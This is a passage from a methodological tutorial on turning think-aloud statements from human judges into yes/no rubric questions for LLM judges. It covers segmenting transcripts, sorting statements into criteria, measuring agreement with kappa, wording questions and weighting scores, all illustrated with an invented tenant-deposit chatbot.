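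To test whether the model's statements draw on the sample replies, the developer can run the same prompt with and without them, several times each, and compare the lists. For example, if "legal information should be accurate" appears in both, but "a deadline should come with the place where it applies" appears only when the model has the replies, the second statement probably came from the replies and is the kind of detail she wanted from them. If the lists are nearly the same, the model may be relying mostly on the definition. She could then drop the instruction to avoid sample-specific content, since it may be removing details that came from the replies, and leave the generalising to the analyst.

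### What to record

Model names are often too vague for anyone to repeat the work. "GPT-4", for instance, covers several versions that OpenAI released. Chu and colleagues don't give dated versions or temperature settings for their four models. Borchers and colleagues set a better example by giving an identifier for the version of GPT-4.1 they used and the date they ran it, 30 December 2025.

The developer should save the exact prompt, the sample replies in the order the model received them, and any scores that came with them. She also needs to record the full model identifier, the date, the temperature and any setting for how long the model reasons. She should keep the raw output, including any reasoning the company makes available, because a tidied list may hide that two models used nearly the same words. She should also label each statement with the model, the run and the kind of text it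 came from. Without these labels, an analyst could later mistake a simulated adviser's "where does she live?" for something a real adviser said.

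## Sorting the statements into criteria

Thinking aloud produces a lot of text. In *Scoring TOEFL Essays and TOEFL 2000 Prototype Writing Tasks*, Cumming, Kantor and Powers (2001) recorded ten people who each rated 60 essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Each person's transcripts filled 21 to 56 typed pages. The developer of the tenant chatbot will probably have fewer pages, but she still has to reduce them to a few criteria.

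### Cutting up the transcripts

Cumming and colleagues started a new segment whenever a rater paused for five seconds or more, read out part of an essay, or began or finished an essay. These rules need very little interpretation, so two analysts who follow them will cut a transcript in nearly the same places. The adviser's remark, "Thirty days... (4 s) well, where does she live? That isn't the rule everywhere", would stay one segment because she paused for only four seconds.

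Segments cut this way often contain several points, but a rubric builder wants each statement to concern one quality. If an adviser says, "Nice and short, but he'd laugh at that letter," the analyst should split it into two statements, one about length and one about whether the letter would work.

An analyst can also split a transcript too finely. "That's wrong" means little without the sentence the adviser was reading. *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data*, a 2025 paper on sorting recorded conversations, describes rewriting unclear remarks to include their context. The word "validate", for example, became "I think validation is about applying". Rewritten statements are easier to sort, but they may add meaning the speaker didn't intend, so the analyst should keep the original words beside the new ones.

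Much of a transcript isn't about the quality of the output. In the protocols that Cumming and colleagues coded, about 20% of the raters' recorded behaviour was reading or rereading the essay, and another 10% was stating or revising a score. The analyst can set such passages aside, along with procedural remarks like "I'll do the short ones first".

Some statements about how to do the rating also contain criteria, so the person building the rubric should read these statements before setting them aside. One TOEFL rater was unsure what to compare the essays with and wondered, "is this person ready for university admission?" He was talking about how to do his job, but readiness for university is also a standard for judging an essay.

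Each statement should keep its transcript label and a record of who said it and about which reply. An analyst who later doubts a grouping can then return to the recording. She can also tell whether four similar statements came from four advisers or from one adviser who made the same complaint about four replies.

### How Cumming and colleagues built their scheme

The ten raters in the first phase were a professor and nine graduate students in Toronto, all of whom had taught English as a second or foreign language. The researchers gave them no rating scale, to see which criteria they would use on their own. The raters also helped to analyse the transcripts. The team arrived at 37 categories by checking two earlier lists of what essay raters do against the new transcripts and adding behaviours the lists had missed, such as assessing whether the writer had completed the task.

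In the second phase, the team revised or dropped categories that different members couldn't apply consistently, leaving 35. It also collected new recordings. Seven experienced American raters, who mostly worked with native speakers' writing, assessed 40 TOEFL essays each. Seven raters in Toronto assessed 36 texts by six students, most of them responses to new tasks based on something the students had read or heard. The team then merged some rare categories with similar ones and added one for how writers used their source material. The final scheme has 27 categories, arranged in two rows and three columns. The table gives one example from each cell.

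| | Managing one's own rating | Ideas and organisation | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the text | Reread the essay | Summarise the ideas | Classify errors by type |
| Judging the text | Revise one's own criteria | Assess the reasoning | Consider the vocabulary |

This scheme describes what raters do, and only part of it concerns qualities of a text. Rereading the essay, for example, is something a rater does, so it can't become a rubric question about the essay. Cumming and colleagues therefore made a separate list of the text features that raters mentioned more than once, from topic sentences to apostrophes. This list is closer to what a rubric builder needs, but the team thought it needed more work because raters used different terms for similar things and the same term for different things. It also includes the writer's gender and ethnicity, which a rubric should leave out.

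The team didn't attempt a similar list for the American raters, who often spoke in metaphors. One said of an essay, "It clears its throat and doesn't go any further." An analyst could put this under length or under the development of ideas. If she can't tell which from the rest of the transcript, she should ask the rater.

### Twelve statements about the tenant chatbot

In this invented example, four housing advisers, A to D, have thought aloud about replies to tenants who want their deposits back. The analyst has sorted twelve of their statements into four criteria.

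| | Statement | Adviser | Reply | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a deadline without establishing which law applies | A | 1 | Local law |
| 2 | Sends the tenant to a deposit scheme in another country | B | 4 | Local law |
| 3 | Begins by asking for the tenant's city (praise) | C | 2 | Local law |
| 4 | Jumps from a phone call to a court case | A | 1 | Next steps |
| 5 | Doesn't say what to put in a letter to the landlord | D | 1 | Next steps |
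| 6 | Lists the steps in the order she should take them (praise) | B | 3 | Next steps |
| 7 | Tells her to go to court but not which court | C | 5 | Local law or next steps |
| 8 | Uses "adjudication" without explaining it | A | 3 | Clarity |
| 9 | Leaves the main advice until the fourth paragraph | D | 2 | Clarity |
| 10 | Uses short, plain sentences (praise) | C | 4 | Clarity |
| 11 | Gives the same advice twice | B | 5 | Clarity |
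| 12 | Suggests threatening to report the landlord to the tax office unless he pays | D | 6 | Risk to the tenant |

If the analyst had sorted praise and criticism separately, statement 3 might have ended up under a different criterion from statements 1 and 2.

Statement 7 fits two groups. The right court depends on where the tenant lives, but the adviser may only have meant that the reply leaves out a step. The analyst could file it under both, though the same fault might then cost a reply two "no" answers. A better solution is to write definitions that settle the matter:

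> **Local law:** The deadlines, schemes and courts in the reply apply where the tenant lives, or the reply makes clear that they may not. This includes anything that would need to change if the tenant moved to another country.
>
> **Next steps:** The tenant can tell what to do and in what order. This excludes mistakes about which rules or institutions apply.

Under these definitions, statement 7 belongs to the local law criterion. The analyst should record that decision with the definition so that the next person sorts similar statements the same way.

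Clarity is the loosest of the four groups, covering difficult words, the position of the main advice and repetition. The analyst can test a group by asking whether a reply could easily do well on one part and badly on another. A reply in plain words can still leave its main advice until the end, so she might split clarity into wording and arrangement if she had more statements about each.

Only adviser D pointed out, in statement 12, that the threat could count as blackmail in some places. The analyst has given this point its own criterion, though it would be easy to file it under next steps and forget it.

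### Choosing groups before or after reading the statements

The developer could have named her groups in advance, such as accuracy, completeness and tone. That would have made sorting quick and let her compare her results with those of other projects that used the same groups. But an analyst with fixed groups tends to put every statement into one of them, even when it fits poorly. The developer might have put the threat about the tax office under tone, where it would look like a complaint about rudeness.

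If the analyst forms the groups from the statements themselves, she is more likely to notice something new. But another analyst might form different groups, and so might the same analyst if she read the statements in a different order. Cumming and colleagues took a middle course, starting from earlier lists and revising them based on the transcripts.

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a much larger scale, using language models to collect the criteria that researchers had applied to machine-written text in thousands of conference papers. Matching criteria by similar names alone would have merged ones such as factual correctness and factual consistency, even though a summary that repeats a false claim from its source is consistent but incorrect.

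A model matched each criterion to an existing classification with 111 categories and marked how well it fitted. The researchers grouped the poor fits by similarity of meaning and found four categories that the classification lacked. They added two more categories because these were common, and the model then sorted the poor fits again. Two people rated a sample of 155 results from 1 to 5, with average scores of 4.45 and 4.81. These ratings are encouraging, but approving a category already chosen is easier than choosing the same one independently.

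The developer can use the same approach with her statements. She sorts half of them into groups without choosing the groups in advance, then writes a definition for each group. She sorts the other half using those definitions and puts any statement that doesn't fit into a group called "none of these". If many similar statements end up in that group, she needs another criterion.

### Sorting with a language model

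InteractEval uses two GPT-4 prompts to sort the statements. In the first, GPT-4 receives the combined statements of people and models for one dimension, along with the dimension's definition. It is instructed to list up to five criteria that are "continually mentioned" in the statements and to remove any that are ambiguous or redundant. In the second, GPT-4 groups the statements under those criteria and may remove statements that are "redundant or confusing". For coherence, one criterion was logical flow, and the statements under it included advice to check whether sentences relate to each other.

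The model derives the criteria from the statements in the first prompt, then sorts the statements into those fixed criteria in the second. The second prompt has no group for statements that fit nowhere, so the model has to force them into a criterion or leave them out. A statement may be confusing only because it is badly worded, like "well, where does she live?" without its context. The model returns only the criteria and the statements under them, so a developer has to compare the original and sorted lists to see what it removed.

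She can fix most of this by changing the prompts. She numbers every statement, asks the model to return the numbers, and requires each one to appear somewhere, if necessary under "none of these" with a reason. A short script can then check that none are missing. The numbers also keep each statement linked to its speaker and stop the model from rewording it.

Chu and colleagues tested limits from three to nine criteria and found that the resulting checklists agreed best with human scores when the limit was five. They suggest that a smaller number leaves out important parts of a dimension, while a larger number produces overlapping criteria.

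This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish five criteria as a general rule. It covered only four dimensions of news summaries, and the researchers used the same two samples of summaries for their main results. More criteria also lead to more questions, so the test changed the length of the checklist as well as how finely it divided each dimension. A developer should treat five as a starting point and try a few other numbers on her own replies.

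The main attraction of automatic sorting is speed. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a diagram of the calculations the player had considered. After dropping unusable recordings, the researchers had 4,947 attempts by 541 people.

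Two of the researchers also coded 50 attempts by hand, which took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes. At that rate, the full set would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded it in less than two hours for $74. To measure agreement, Wurgaft and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one coder's diagram into another's, and adjusted for the size of the diagrams. All seven models they tested agreed with the two people less than the people agreed with each other, although the results for the best models overlapped considerably with the human results.

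Newer models may come closer, but arithmetic is an unusually favourable case because software could check a diagram for impossible calculations and send it back to the model for correction, up to five times. No program can check in the same way whether the statement "that's a big leap" belongs under next steps.

The study also shows why someone should check what automatic filters remove. The researchers dropped 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the game. Some contained only phrases such as "Thank you", which the transcription software tends to produce from silence. A filter can easily recognise such phrases, but it might also remove an adviser's short question about where the tenant lives.

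### Measuring agreement between sorters

The developer can check the definitions by having two people sort the same statements independently. Suppose they sort 50 statements into the four criteria and agree on 40, so the observed agreement is 0.8. Some of that agreement would be due to chance. If each person puts 40% of the statements under local law, 30% under next steps, 20% under clarity and 10% under risk, the agreement expected by chance is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.3.

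*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.8 - 0.3}{1 - 0.3} = 0.71$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly call values from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". With only 50 statements, though, a kappa of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about 0.55 to 0.87.

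Overall kappa can be good even when people apply one criterion inconsistently. Suppose each person puts five statements under risk to the tenant, but only two statements are on both lists. They still agree about whether to include 44 of the 50 statements (88%), because both leave most of them out. They would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa for this criterion is only 0.33. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) reports 93% agreement but a kappa of 0.20 for one of its themes.

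The developer should therefore calculate kappa for each criterion separately. She can then also include statements that belong to two groups, since the sorters answer yes or no for each group. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users push back, agreement between human and machine coders ranged from 0.87 for one category to 0.21 for another. The study also had three language models predict which of the 17 categories independent readers would agree on. Their combined ranking correlated only weakly with the actual agreement (0.28), and the correlation wasn't statistically significant. Asking a model which definitions are unclear is therefore a poor substitute for having people use them.

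Kappa can also measure how well a model's sorting matches a person's. *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) compared GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o with two people who had agreed on how to code 204 pieces of transcript. For each of three themes, at least one model reached a kappa above 0.6 after the researchers refined the prompts and settings. The paper attributes a kappa of 0.7 on one theme to that theme's clear, objective definition, which suggests that clarifying definitions helps models as well as people.

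Cumming and colleagues reported percentage agreement rather than kappa. Their two coders agreed on 84% of 587 decisions at first, and on 90% of 358 decisions in a later check. With 35 categories to choose from, chance agreement was probably below 10%, so kappa would have been only slightly lower than these percentages. But the coders had helped develop the categories and discussed them for months, so people who had only the written definitions might agree less.

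When kappa is low, the two sorters should go through their disagreements and rewrite the definitions, then test them on statements that neither has sorted. High agreement shows only that people can apply the criteria consistently. Two people could agree perfectly on which statements concern the number of paragraphs, and the developer might still not want that criterion.

### Frequency and importance

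How often judges mention a criterion is not a reliable measure of its importance. For the TOEFL raters in Toronto, the amount of writing accounted for 7.4% of coded behaviour, more than any other judgment about the text itself, while coherence accounted for 1.2%. Yet when a questionnaire asked the ten raters what makes writing especially effective, nine named organisation and two named the amount written. Length may come up often because it is quick to notice and easy to mention. But it may also have influenced scores more than the raters realised, so the questionnaire doesn't settle how important it was.

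The counts also depend on who is speaking and what they are reading. Ideas and organisation made up 34% of the American raters' coded behaviour and 20% of the Toronto raters', though the samples were too small and uneven for a test of statistical significance. When the Toronto raters read the new tasks, the share for task completion rose from 1.4% to between 5.4% and 7.2%. The rise may have come from the tasks, which gave writers more instructions to follow, rather than from a change in the raters' idea of good writing.

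Merging rare categories can hide important differences. Cumming and colleagues put the seriousness and frequency of errors in one category, partly because raters seldom mentioned either. This does little harm in a description of how raters work, but in a rubric it could put ten spelling mistakes in the same category as one wrong legal deadline. The researchers point out that a rare behaviour can be a major decision, such as choosing how to approach the whole set of essays.

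Only one of the twelve statements in the tenant example mentions the threat about the tax office. But if only adviser D read reply 6, everyone who had a chance to notice the problem mentioned it. A prompt for what the statements "continually" mention would probably miss it, and a limit of five criteria makes that more likely. Chu and colleagues' way of testing the number of criteria might not reveal the omission. If hardly any replies contain such a threat, a checklist that leaves it out can agree with human scores almost as well as one that includes it.

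Wu (2022), in *Establishing an Operational Model of Rating Scale Construction for English Writing Assessment*, used a separate step to decide how much each part of a scale should count. The study, which Chu and colleagues built on, produced a scale for rating summaries written by university students in China. Wu drew 20 text features from the national standards for English, the theory of summary writing, eight teachers' comments on sample summaries and personal judgment. In all, 325 university English teachers, four assessment experts and 60 students took part.

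Wu then grouped the 20 features into dimensions, using expert judgment and a factor analysis of responses to a large survey. Factor analysis finds items whose ratings rise and fall together. If teachers who rate linking words highly also tend to rate paragraph order highly, the two features may belong to one dimension. An analyst would group features by meaning, but factor analysis uses only the survey responses. Experts still need to check the results, since people can give two items similar ratings for unrelated reasons.

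Wu set the weights of the dimensions with regression and expert judgment. Regression estimates how much an outcome, such as an overall score, changes with each dimension when the others stay the same, so a dimension that people rarely mention can still receive a large weight. But regression needs enough examples. If only one of 100 scored replies suggests an illegal threat, the estimated weight for that fault depends on a single score.

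The developer has to ask directly how serious rare faults are. Once an adviser has finished thinking aloud, the moderator can ask her to rate how much harm each fault she mentioned could do to a tenant, from a minor nuisance to losing a home or facing prosecution. The analyst keeps every fault with a high rating, even if only one adviser mentioned it. She can then show reply 6 to the other three advisers without pointing out the threat. If they object to the threat too, she has more evidence for the criterion. If they don't, she can ask a lawyer whether adviser D was right.

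## Writing the rubric questions

The developer has four criteria for a helpful reply: local law, next steps, clarity and risk to the tenant. A judge model can't usefully answer yes or no to "next steps", so she has to turn each criterion into questions about things the model can find in a reply. She should take those things from the advisers' statements, which are what the sessions added to the definition of helpfulness.

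### InteractEval's three prompts

Chu and colleagues wrote their questions with three GPT-4 prompts. The first contains the definition of a dimension and its criteria, with the statements sorted under each. GPT-4 looks for features that the statements under a criterion share, then writes one main question for that criterion. With the second prompt, it breaks each main question into more specific sub-questions. With the third, it checks the sub-questions, merges similar ones, and edits or drops any that break the rules. The remaining questions form the checklist.

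The rules are similar in all three prompts. Each question must have a yes or no answer, use concepts from its criterion or dimension, and leave little room for subjective judgment. A "yes" must always count in the text's favour. The second and third prompts add that sub-questions should overlap as little as possible.

The statements appear only in the first prompt. The second contains the definition, the criteria and the main questions, and the third contains the definition and the sub-questions. Suppose the main question for local law were "Does the legal information fit the tenant's situation?" GPT-4 would write the sub-questions without the adviser's complaint about a deposit scheme in another country in its prompt. It might still produce a sub-question about deposit schemes, but that sub-question wouldn't come from the think-aloud session. A developer can prevent this by including the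 statements in all three prompts.

For every dimension, the first prompt also includes an instruction to GPT-4 that the questions should evaluate a summary's "accuracy and relevance". SummEval scores accuracy under consistency and treats relevance as a separate dimension, so this instruction may lead to questions about accuracy or relevance in the checklists for other dimensions.

### Faults in the published checklists

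Chu and colleagues published four checklists for news summaries and seven for essays. Some of the questions are good, such as one in the coherence checklist that directs the judge to particular words by asking whether pronouns and references are clear. Three other questions each have a different fault.

| Question | Checklist | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the summary logically organized?" | Relevance | It belongs to another dimension |
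| "Does the summary effectively use both active and passive voice?" | Fluency | The feature isn't a merit |
| "Are relevant literary devices used to enhance the presentation of ideas?" | Conventions | It may not apply |

SummEval defines relevance as the selection of important content. A summary can select the right content and present it in a muddled order, so organisation belongs under coherence. Two of the 11 relevance questions concern organisation or structure, and two others, on accurate events and personal opinions, fit consistency better. The questions about organisation may come from the experts' remarks. When Chu and colleagues asked four experts to compare the human and model statements, one thought that some of the human relevance statements could be about coherence. The question about events may come from the first prompt, which mentions accuracy. The validating pass should have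 caught both problems, because its prompt includes the definition of relevance.

A short summary entirely in the active voice can be fluent, but it would get a "no" on the question about voice. The question may also have come from a person. One of the experts gave "at least two interrogatives" as an example of the specific requirements in the human fluency statements. Perhaps someone liked the variety of sentences in one sample, and the remark became a requirement for every summary. But GPT-4 could just as easily have invented the requirement while expanding a broader question about style. *RubricBench* (2026) compared human and model-written rubrics and found that 17.9% of the models' criteria had the lowest rating for how essential they were, a significantly larger share than among the human criteria.

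The question about literary devices has no right answer for an essay that doesn't use or need them. The judge can't answer "does not apply", so must either penalise plain writing with a "no" or credit the essay with a "yes" for devices it doesn't use. The question itself is flawed, but the checklist probably went wrong earlier, when GPT-4 chose the criteria or even when the judges made their remarks. Conventions in writing usually means spelling, punctuation and capitalisation, but only three of the 12 questions cover these, and several of the others resemble the checklist for cohesion. The paper doesn't show which statement led to which question, so these explanations are guesses.

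The checklists also break the rule about overlap. The coherence checklist has one question about whether the level of detail stays consistent and another about whether it shifts suddenly. In the consistency checklist, a single error, such as an invented death toll, could lead to a "no" on three of the seven questions, because the summary adds new facts, misrepresents the source and includes facts that nobody can trace to it.

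A checklist can contain such questions and still produce reasonable scores, because well-written texts tend to do well on most questions. But a model rewarded for using the passive voice will probably use it more, whether or not its summaries improve.

### When every "yes" is favourable

If every "yes" is favourable, anyone can read the score as a share of good answers. But many of the advisers' remarks are about faults, which are awkward to turn into questions where "yes" is favourable. For example, the phraseology checklist includes a question about whether inaccuracies are "infrequent and negligible". In their prompts, Chu and colleagues call for questions about the presence of good things rather than the absence of bad ones, but they suggest asking whether a summary "avoids" negative elements, which is still a question about absence.

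*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) derives criteria from experts' comments on documents. Each criterion must describe something present in the document, which can be a fault. For example, the paper rejects "The artifact should include concrete evidence" in favour of a criterion describing a claim that lacks the evidence it needs. Such a criterion stays closer to what the expert noticed, and a judge can quote the offending claim.

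The rule also means that a judge model's general tendency to answer yes or no can skew the score, because when every "yes" is favourable, the bias moves all the answers in the same direction. Braun tested for this bias with more than 37,000 variations of survey-style questions in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Braun found a bias towards "no" in English, whereas people tend to agree. The 2026 paper's own experiments found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". The developer can check for such a bias by asking some questions in both directions, for instance whether a reply explains its legal terms and whether it leaves any unexplained.

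A rubric with only positive questions can also give a harmful reply the same score as an unhelpful one. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote positive criteria from a reference answer, then read each response and added negative criteria for its errors. One model's response to a question about the colloquial names for two Iraqi banknotes met none of the five positive criteria, worth 37 points in total, and contained six errors, so it scored −26. Without the negative criteria, it would have scored 0, the same as a response saying "I don't know".

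The negative criteria differed between responses, which makes the scores harder to compare. A fixed checklist avoids this, but its author has to anticipate the errors. The advisers' complaints are a good first source of errors to include.

### How much detail to keep

Each question also has to work for replies that the advisers never saw. The adviser's "Thirty days... well, where does she live?" could become any of these:

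1. Does the reply say where the 30-day deadline applies?
2. Does the reply say where its deadline applies?
3. Does the legal information fit the tenant's circumstances?
4. Is the reply accurate?

The first is too narrow, because another reply may give a deadline of 14 days. The second works for any reply that gives a deadline. The third and fourth require the judge model to infer what the adviser noticed. InteractEval's instruction to leave out sample-specific content helps prevent questions like the first, but it can lead to questions as general as the third or fourth. The developer should remove only enough detail to make the question work for the replies she plans to grade.

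Many recent projects avoid this problem by writing separate criteria for each task. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a test of professional judgment, requires criteria to refer to specific data from the task. One task is to plan how a company should communicate a second round of layoffs. An early criterion was whether the response identified the remaining employees as the audience. A response could meet it just by restating the task, so the revised criterion also requires an explanation of why those employees matter most.

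### Current rules for wording

Projects in 2026 give similar advice about wording. A question should contain the facts the judge needs. Abdoli and colleagues would replace "Mentions the capital of Canada" with a criterion that names Ottawa, and they would list the 2023 Nobel Prize winners in physics in any criterion about them. One question in the tenant checklist can't include every country's rules, so the developer can attach a list of deadlines and deposit schemes by location that an adviser has checked and dated.

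A question should also be specific, but making it more specific can change what it measures. The guidelines for *GIM* (2026), a test of problem-solving, replace "clearly formatted to be easy to read" with "Uses a bullet-point list". The new version is easier to check, but a reply can use bullet points and still be hard to read.

The most common rule is to test one condition per criterion. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) would split a criterion that requires a response to identify George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which describes a rubric for Saudi dialect and culture, explains that a response could otherwise be both right and wrong under the same criterion.

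Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how scores on medical rubrics change when criteria containing several conditions are split into separate items. The items shared the original points, and the same judge model regraded the same answers. Splitting criteria that required "at least one of the following" lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points in the conversations affected, because answers that met one condition no longer earned full marks. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores by about 19 points, because answers could now earn partial credit. Splitting didn't change the ranking of six models compared under the same judges.

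The change in scores doesn't show that the split version is better. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a doctor may want to give full marks for any one of three suitable treatments. The developer should therefore keep an "or" when any one option is enough, and split an "and" unless the conditions are useful only together.

### Questions for the tenant chatbot

Three of the developer's first attempts needed repair.

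| First version | Problem | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply make clear that the deadline depends on where the tenant lives? | If the tenant has named her city, a good reply can give its deadline without discussing other places | Does the reply say where its deadline applies, or ask where the tenant lives before giving one? |
| Is the reply clear, with the main advice in the first paragraph? | It has two conditions, one vague and the other too strict | Does the reply explain each legal term it uses? Does the main advice come within the first two paragraphs? |
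| Does the reply avoid advice that could harm the tenant? | The judge has to guess which harms count | Does the reply suggest threatening to report the landlord for something unrelated to the deposit? |

The two-paragraph limit comes from two remarks about reply 2. Adviser C liked that the reply began by asking for the tenant's city, while adviser D complained that the main advice came in the fourth paragraph. Requiring the advice in the first paragraph could penalise the opening that C praised.

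The full checklist keeps each question beside the statements it came from, with their numbers from the sorting stage.

| Criterion | Question | Source statements |
|---|---|---|
| Local law | Does the reply say where its deadline applies, or ask where the tenant lives before giving one? | 1: Gives a deadline without establishing which law applies. 3: Begins by asking for the tenant's city (praise) |
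| Local law | If the reply names a deposit scheme, is it on the attached list for the tenant's location? | 2: Sends the tenant to a deposit scheme in another country |
| Local law | If the reply sends the tenant to court, does it say which court? | 7: Tells her to go to court but not which court |
| Next steps | Does the reply explain how to ask for the deposit in writing before going to court? | 4: Jumps from a phone call to a court case. 5: Doesn't say what to put in a letter to the landlord |
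| Next steps | Does the reply give the steps in the order the tenant should take them? | 6: Lists the steps in the order she should take them (praise) |
| Clarity | Does the reply explain each legal term it uses? | 8: Uses "adjudication" without explaining it |
| Clarity | Does the main advice come within the first two paragraphs? | 9: Leaves the main advice until the fourth paragraph |
| Clarity | Can a reader follow every sentence without rereading it? | 10: Uses short, plain sentences (praise) |
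| Clarity | Does the reply give each piece of advice only once? | 11: Gives the same advice twice |
| Risk to the tenant | Does the reply suggest threatening to report the landlord for something unrelated to the deposit? (A yes is a fault) | 12: Suggests threatening to report the landlord to the tax office unless he pays |

Statements 1 and 3 share a question because one describes a fault and the other a way to avoid it. With separate questions, reply 1 would lose credit twice for ignoring the tenant's location. Statements 4 and 5 also share a question, after adviser A confirmed that a written request was the step missing between the phone call and court.

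The two questions that begin with "if" need a third answer, "does not apply", which removes the question from the reply's total. The question about a written request shouldn't have this option, because Reply 1, which never mentions a letter, would then escape the criticism that led to the question.

The question about rereading still leaves room for judgment. A maximum sentence length would be easier to check, but it would reward choppy writing and miss short sentences that are hard to understand.

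The source statements help when someone wants to change a question. If a colleague thinks the two-paragraph limit is arbitrary, she can look up what the advisers said about reply 2 and suggest a better way to capture it.

### Yes/no or graded answers

Yes/no questions make it easier for judges to agree. Chen and colleagues describe work by Mallinar and colleagues, who replaced graded scales with detailed yes/no questions and found that raters agreed significantly more often.

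Some qualities come in degrees. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses three answers: "yes", "part" and "no". Its guidelines warn against criteria so broad that the judge has to rely on an impression, or so mechanical that "part" rarely applies. The tenant question about a written request suits this format. A reply gets "yes" if it explains what to write, "part" if it only tells the tenant to write, and "no" if it does neither.

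Breaking quality into small questions can also hide what is missing from the whole. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang in which, on tasks where completeness mattered, judges who used a detailed rubric to give an overall verdict did better than judges who assessed each item separately. The developer could add a question about whether the tenant could act on the reply without further help. This question would overlap with the others, so she should report its answer separately. If a reply passes every other question but fails this one, the checklist may be missing something.

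### Weights and overriding questions

If every question counts equally, criteria with more questions get more weight. Four of the tenant checklist's ten questions are about clarity and one is about risk, so clarity would make up 40% of the score and an illegal threat 10%. The developer could instead give each criterion a fixed share of the score, or base the weights on the advisers' ratings of how much harm each fault could do.

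Experts don't always choose sensible weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. However, GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by simulating a panel of five experts, so the human experts may sometimes have been right.

Even a large weight may not penalize the worst faults enough. Maloo gives each task five mandatory criteria and ten others, and a response that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. In one task, a manager needs a performance plan for an engineer who has sued a previous employer. A single goal that the engineer could exploit in court can undermine the whole plan. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models tested, met all the mandatory criteria in 27.9% of tasks. Responses that scored zero still met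 about half of the other criteria, so an average would have hidden how badly they had failed.

Such rules also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge model is right 95% of the time on each of five mandatory questions, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly give zero to 23% of the responses that should pass. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research assistants, judge models and people disagreed less often about mandatory criteria than about optional ones, which is somewhat reassuring. The developer should still use as few overriding questions as possible. In the tenant checklist, only the question about threats needs to override the others, and a person can review every reply that gets zero because of it.

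### Trying out the questions

A language model can look for faults in the draft questions, as GPT-4 does in InteractEval's validating pass, but more recent models are still unreliable at this. Dixit and Hosseini had five models check medical criteria for faults. The models agreed closely on whether answers met the criteria (average kappa 0.74 to 0.88), but much less on which criteria were faulty (0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault). Aich and colleagues introduced faults into sound rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify them. It was right 56.7% of the time, but recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. A model's objections are therefore worth reading, but it shouldn't remove questions on its own.

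People can try out the questions too. Xu did this in *Measuring L2 Essay Rating Strategy* (2018), which used think-aloud sessions to write a questionnaire about how raters score essays. The questionnaire doesn't measure essay quality, but Xu turned transcripts into questions in much the same way. Fourteen experienced raters of a national English test in China thought aloud while scoring ten essays. Xu divided the transcripts into 1,210 units, sorted these into 28 subcategories and wrote one questionnaire item for each subcategory.

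Three other raters tried the questionnaire and found no serious problems. Xu then gave it to 450 raters and analysed 367 usable responses. Five items had little relation to the total score, so Xu removed them. A factor analysis then reduced the remaining 23 items to 12. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items vary together, fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. The small pilot could show whether people understood the items, but identifying the redundant or uninformative ones took hundreds of responses.

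The final questionnaire has no items from the largest category in the transcripts, interpreting the essay, which made up 28% of the units. Perhaps nearly all raters interpret essays in similar ways, so items about interpretation would do little to distinguish them. Almost every reply would pass the tenant checklist's question about threats, so the developer should exempt that question from any statistical cut that removes items for failing to distinguish replies.

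## Scoring with the questions and testing the rubric

A judge model can now answer the tenant checklist's ten questions about any new reply. The developer still has to turn the answers into a score and check whether housing advisers would agree with it.

### From answers to a score

Chu and colleagues rescale the share of yes answers to run from 1 to 5, the range of the human scores in SummEval. Their paper doesn't give the formula. The simplest one is linear, and Zhou and Tan use it in their software:

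$$\text{score} = 1 + 4 \times \frac{\text{yes answers}}{\text{questions}}$$

InteractEval's coherence checklist has nine questions, so a summary with seven yes answers scores 1 + 4 × 7/9, or 4.11. Each further yes adds 0.44, and the checklist can give only ten different scores.

The tenant checklist needs two more rules, because some questions may not apply and the question about threats overrides the others. Here are the answers for the reply that gives a 30-day deadline, suggests a phone call and then mentions court.

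| Criterion | Answers about the reply | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Local law | It doesn't say where the deadline applies or which court to use. It names no deposit scheme, so that question doesn't apply | 0 of 2 |
| Next steps | It doesn't explain how to ask in writing, but its steps are in order | 1 of 2 |
| Clarity | It has no unexplained terms, buried advice, difficult sentences or repetition | 4 of 4 |
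| Risk to the tenant | It suggests no threat, so the override has no effect | Not counted |

Five favourable answers out of eight give a score of 3.5. That is generous for a reply that could cost the tenant her deposit, and most of the credit comes from clarity. If the three counted criteria have equal weight, the share falls to 0.5 and the score to 3.0. If local law counts three times as much as clarity, and next steps twice as much, the score is 2.3. The developer should check the weights on other replies, because a sensible score for one reply isn't enough reason to choose them.

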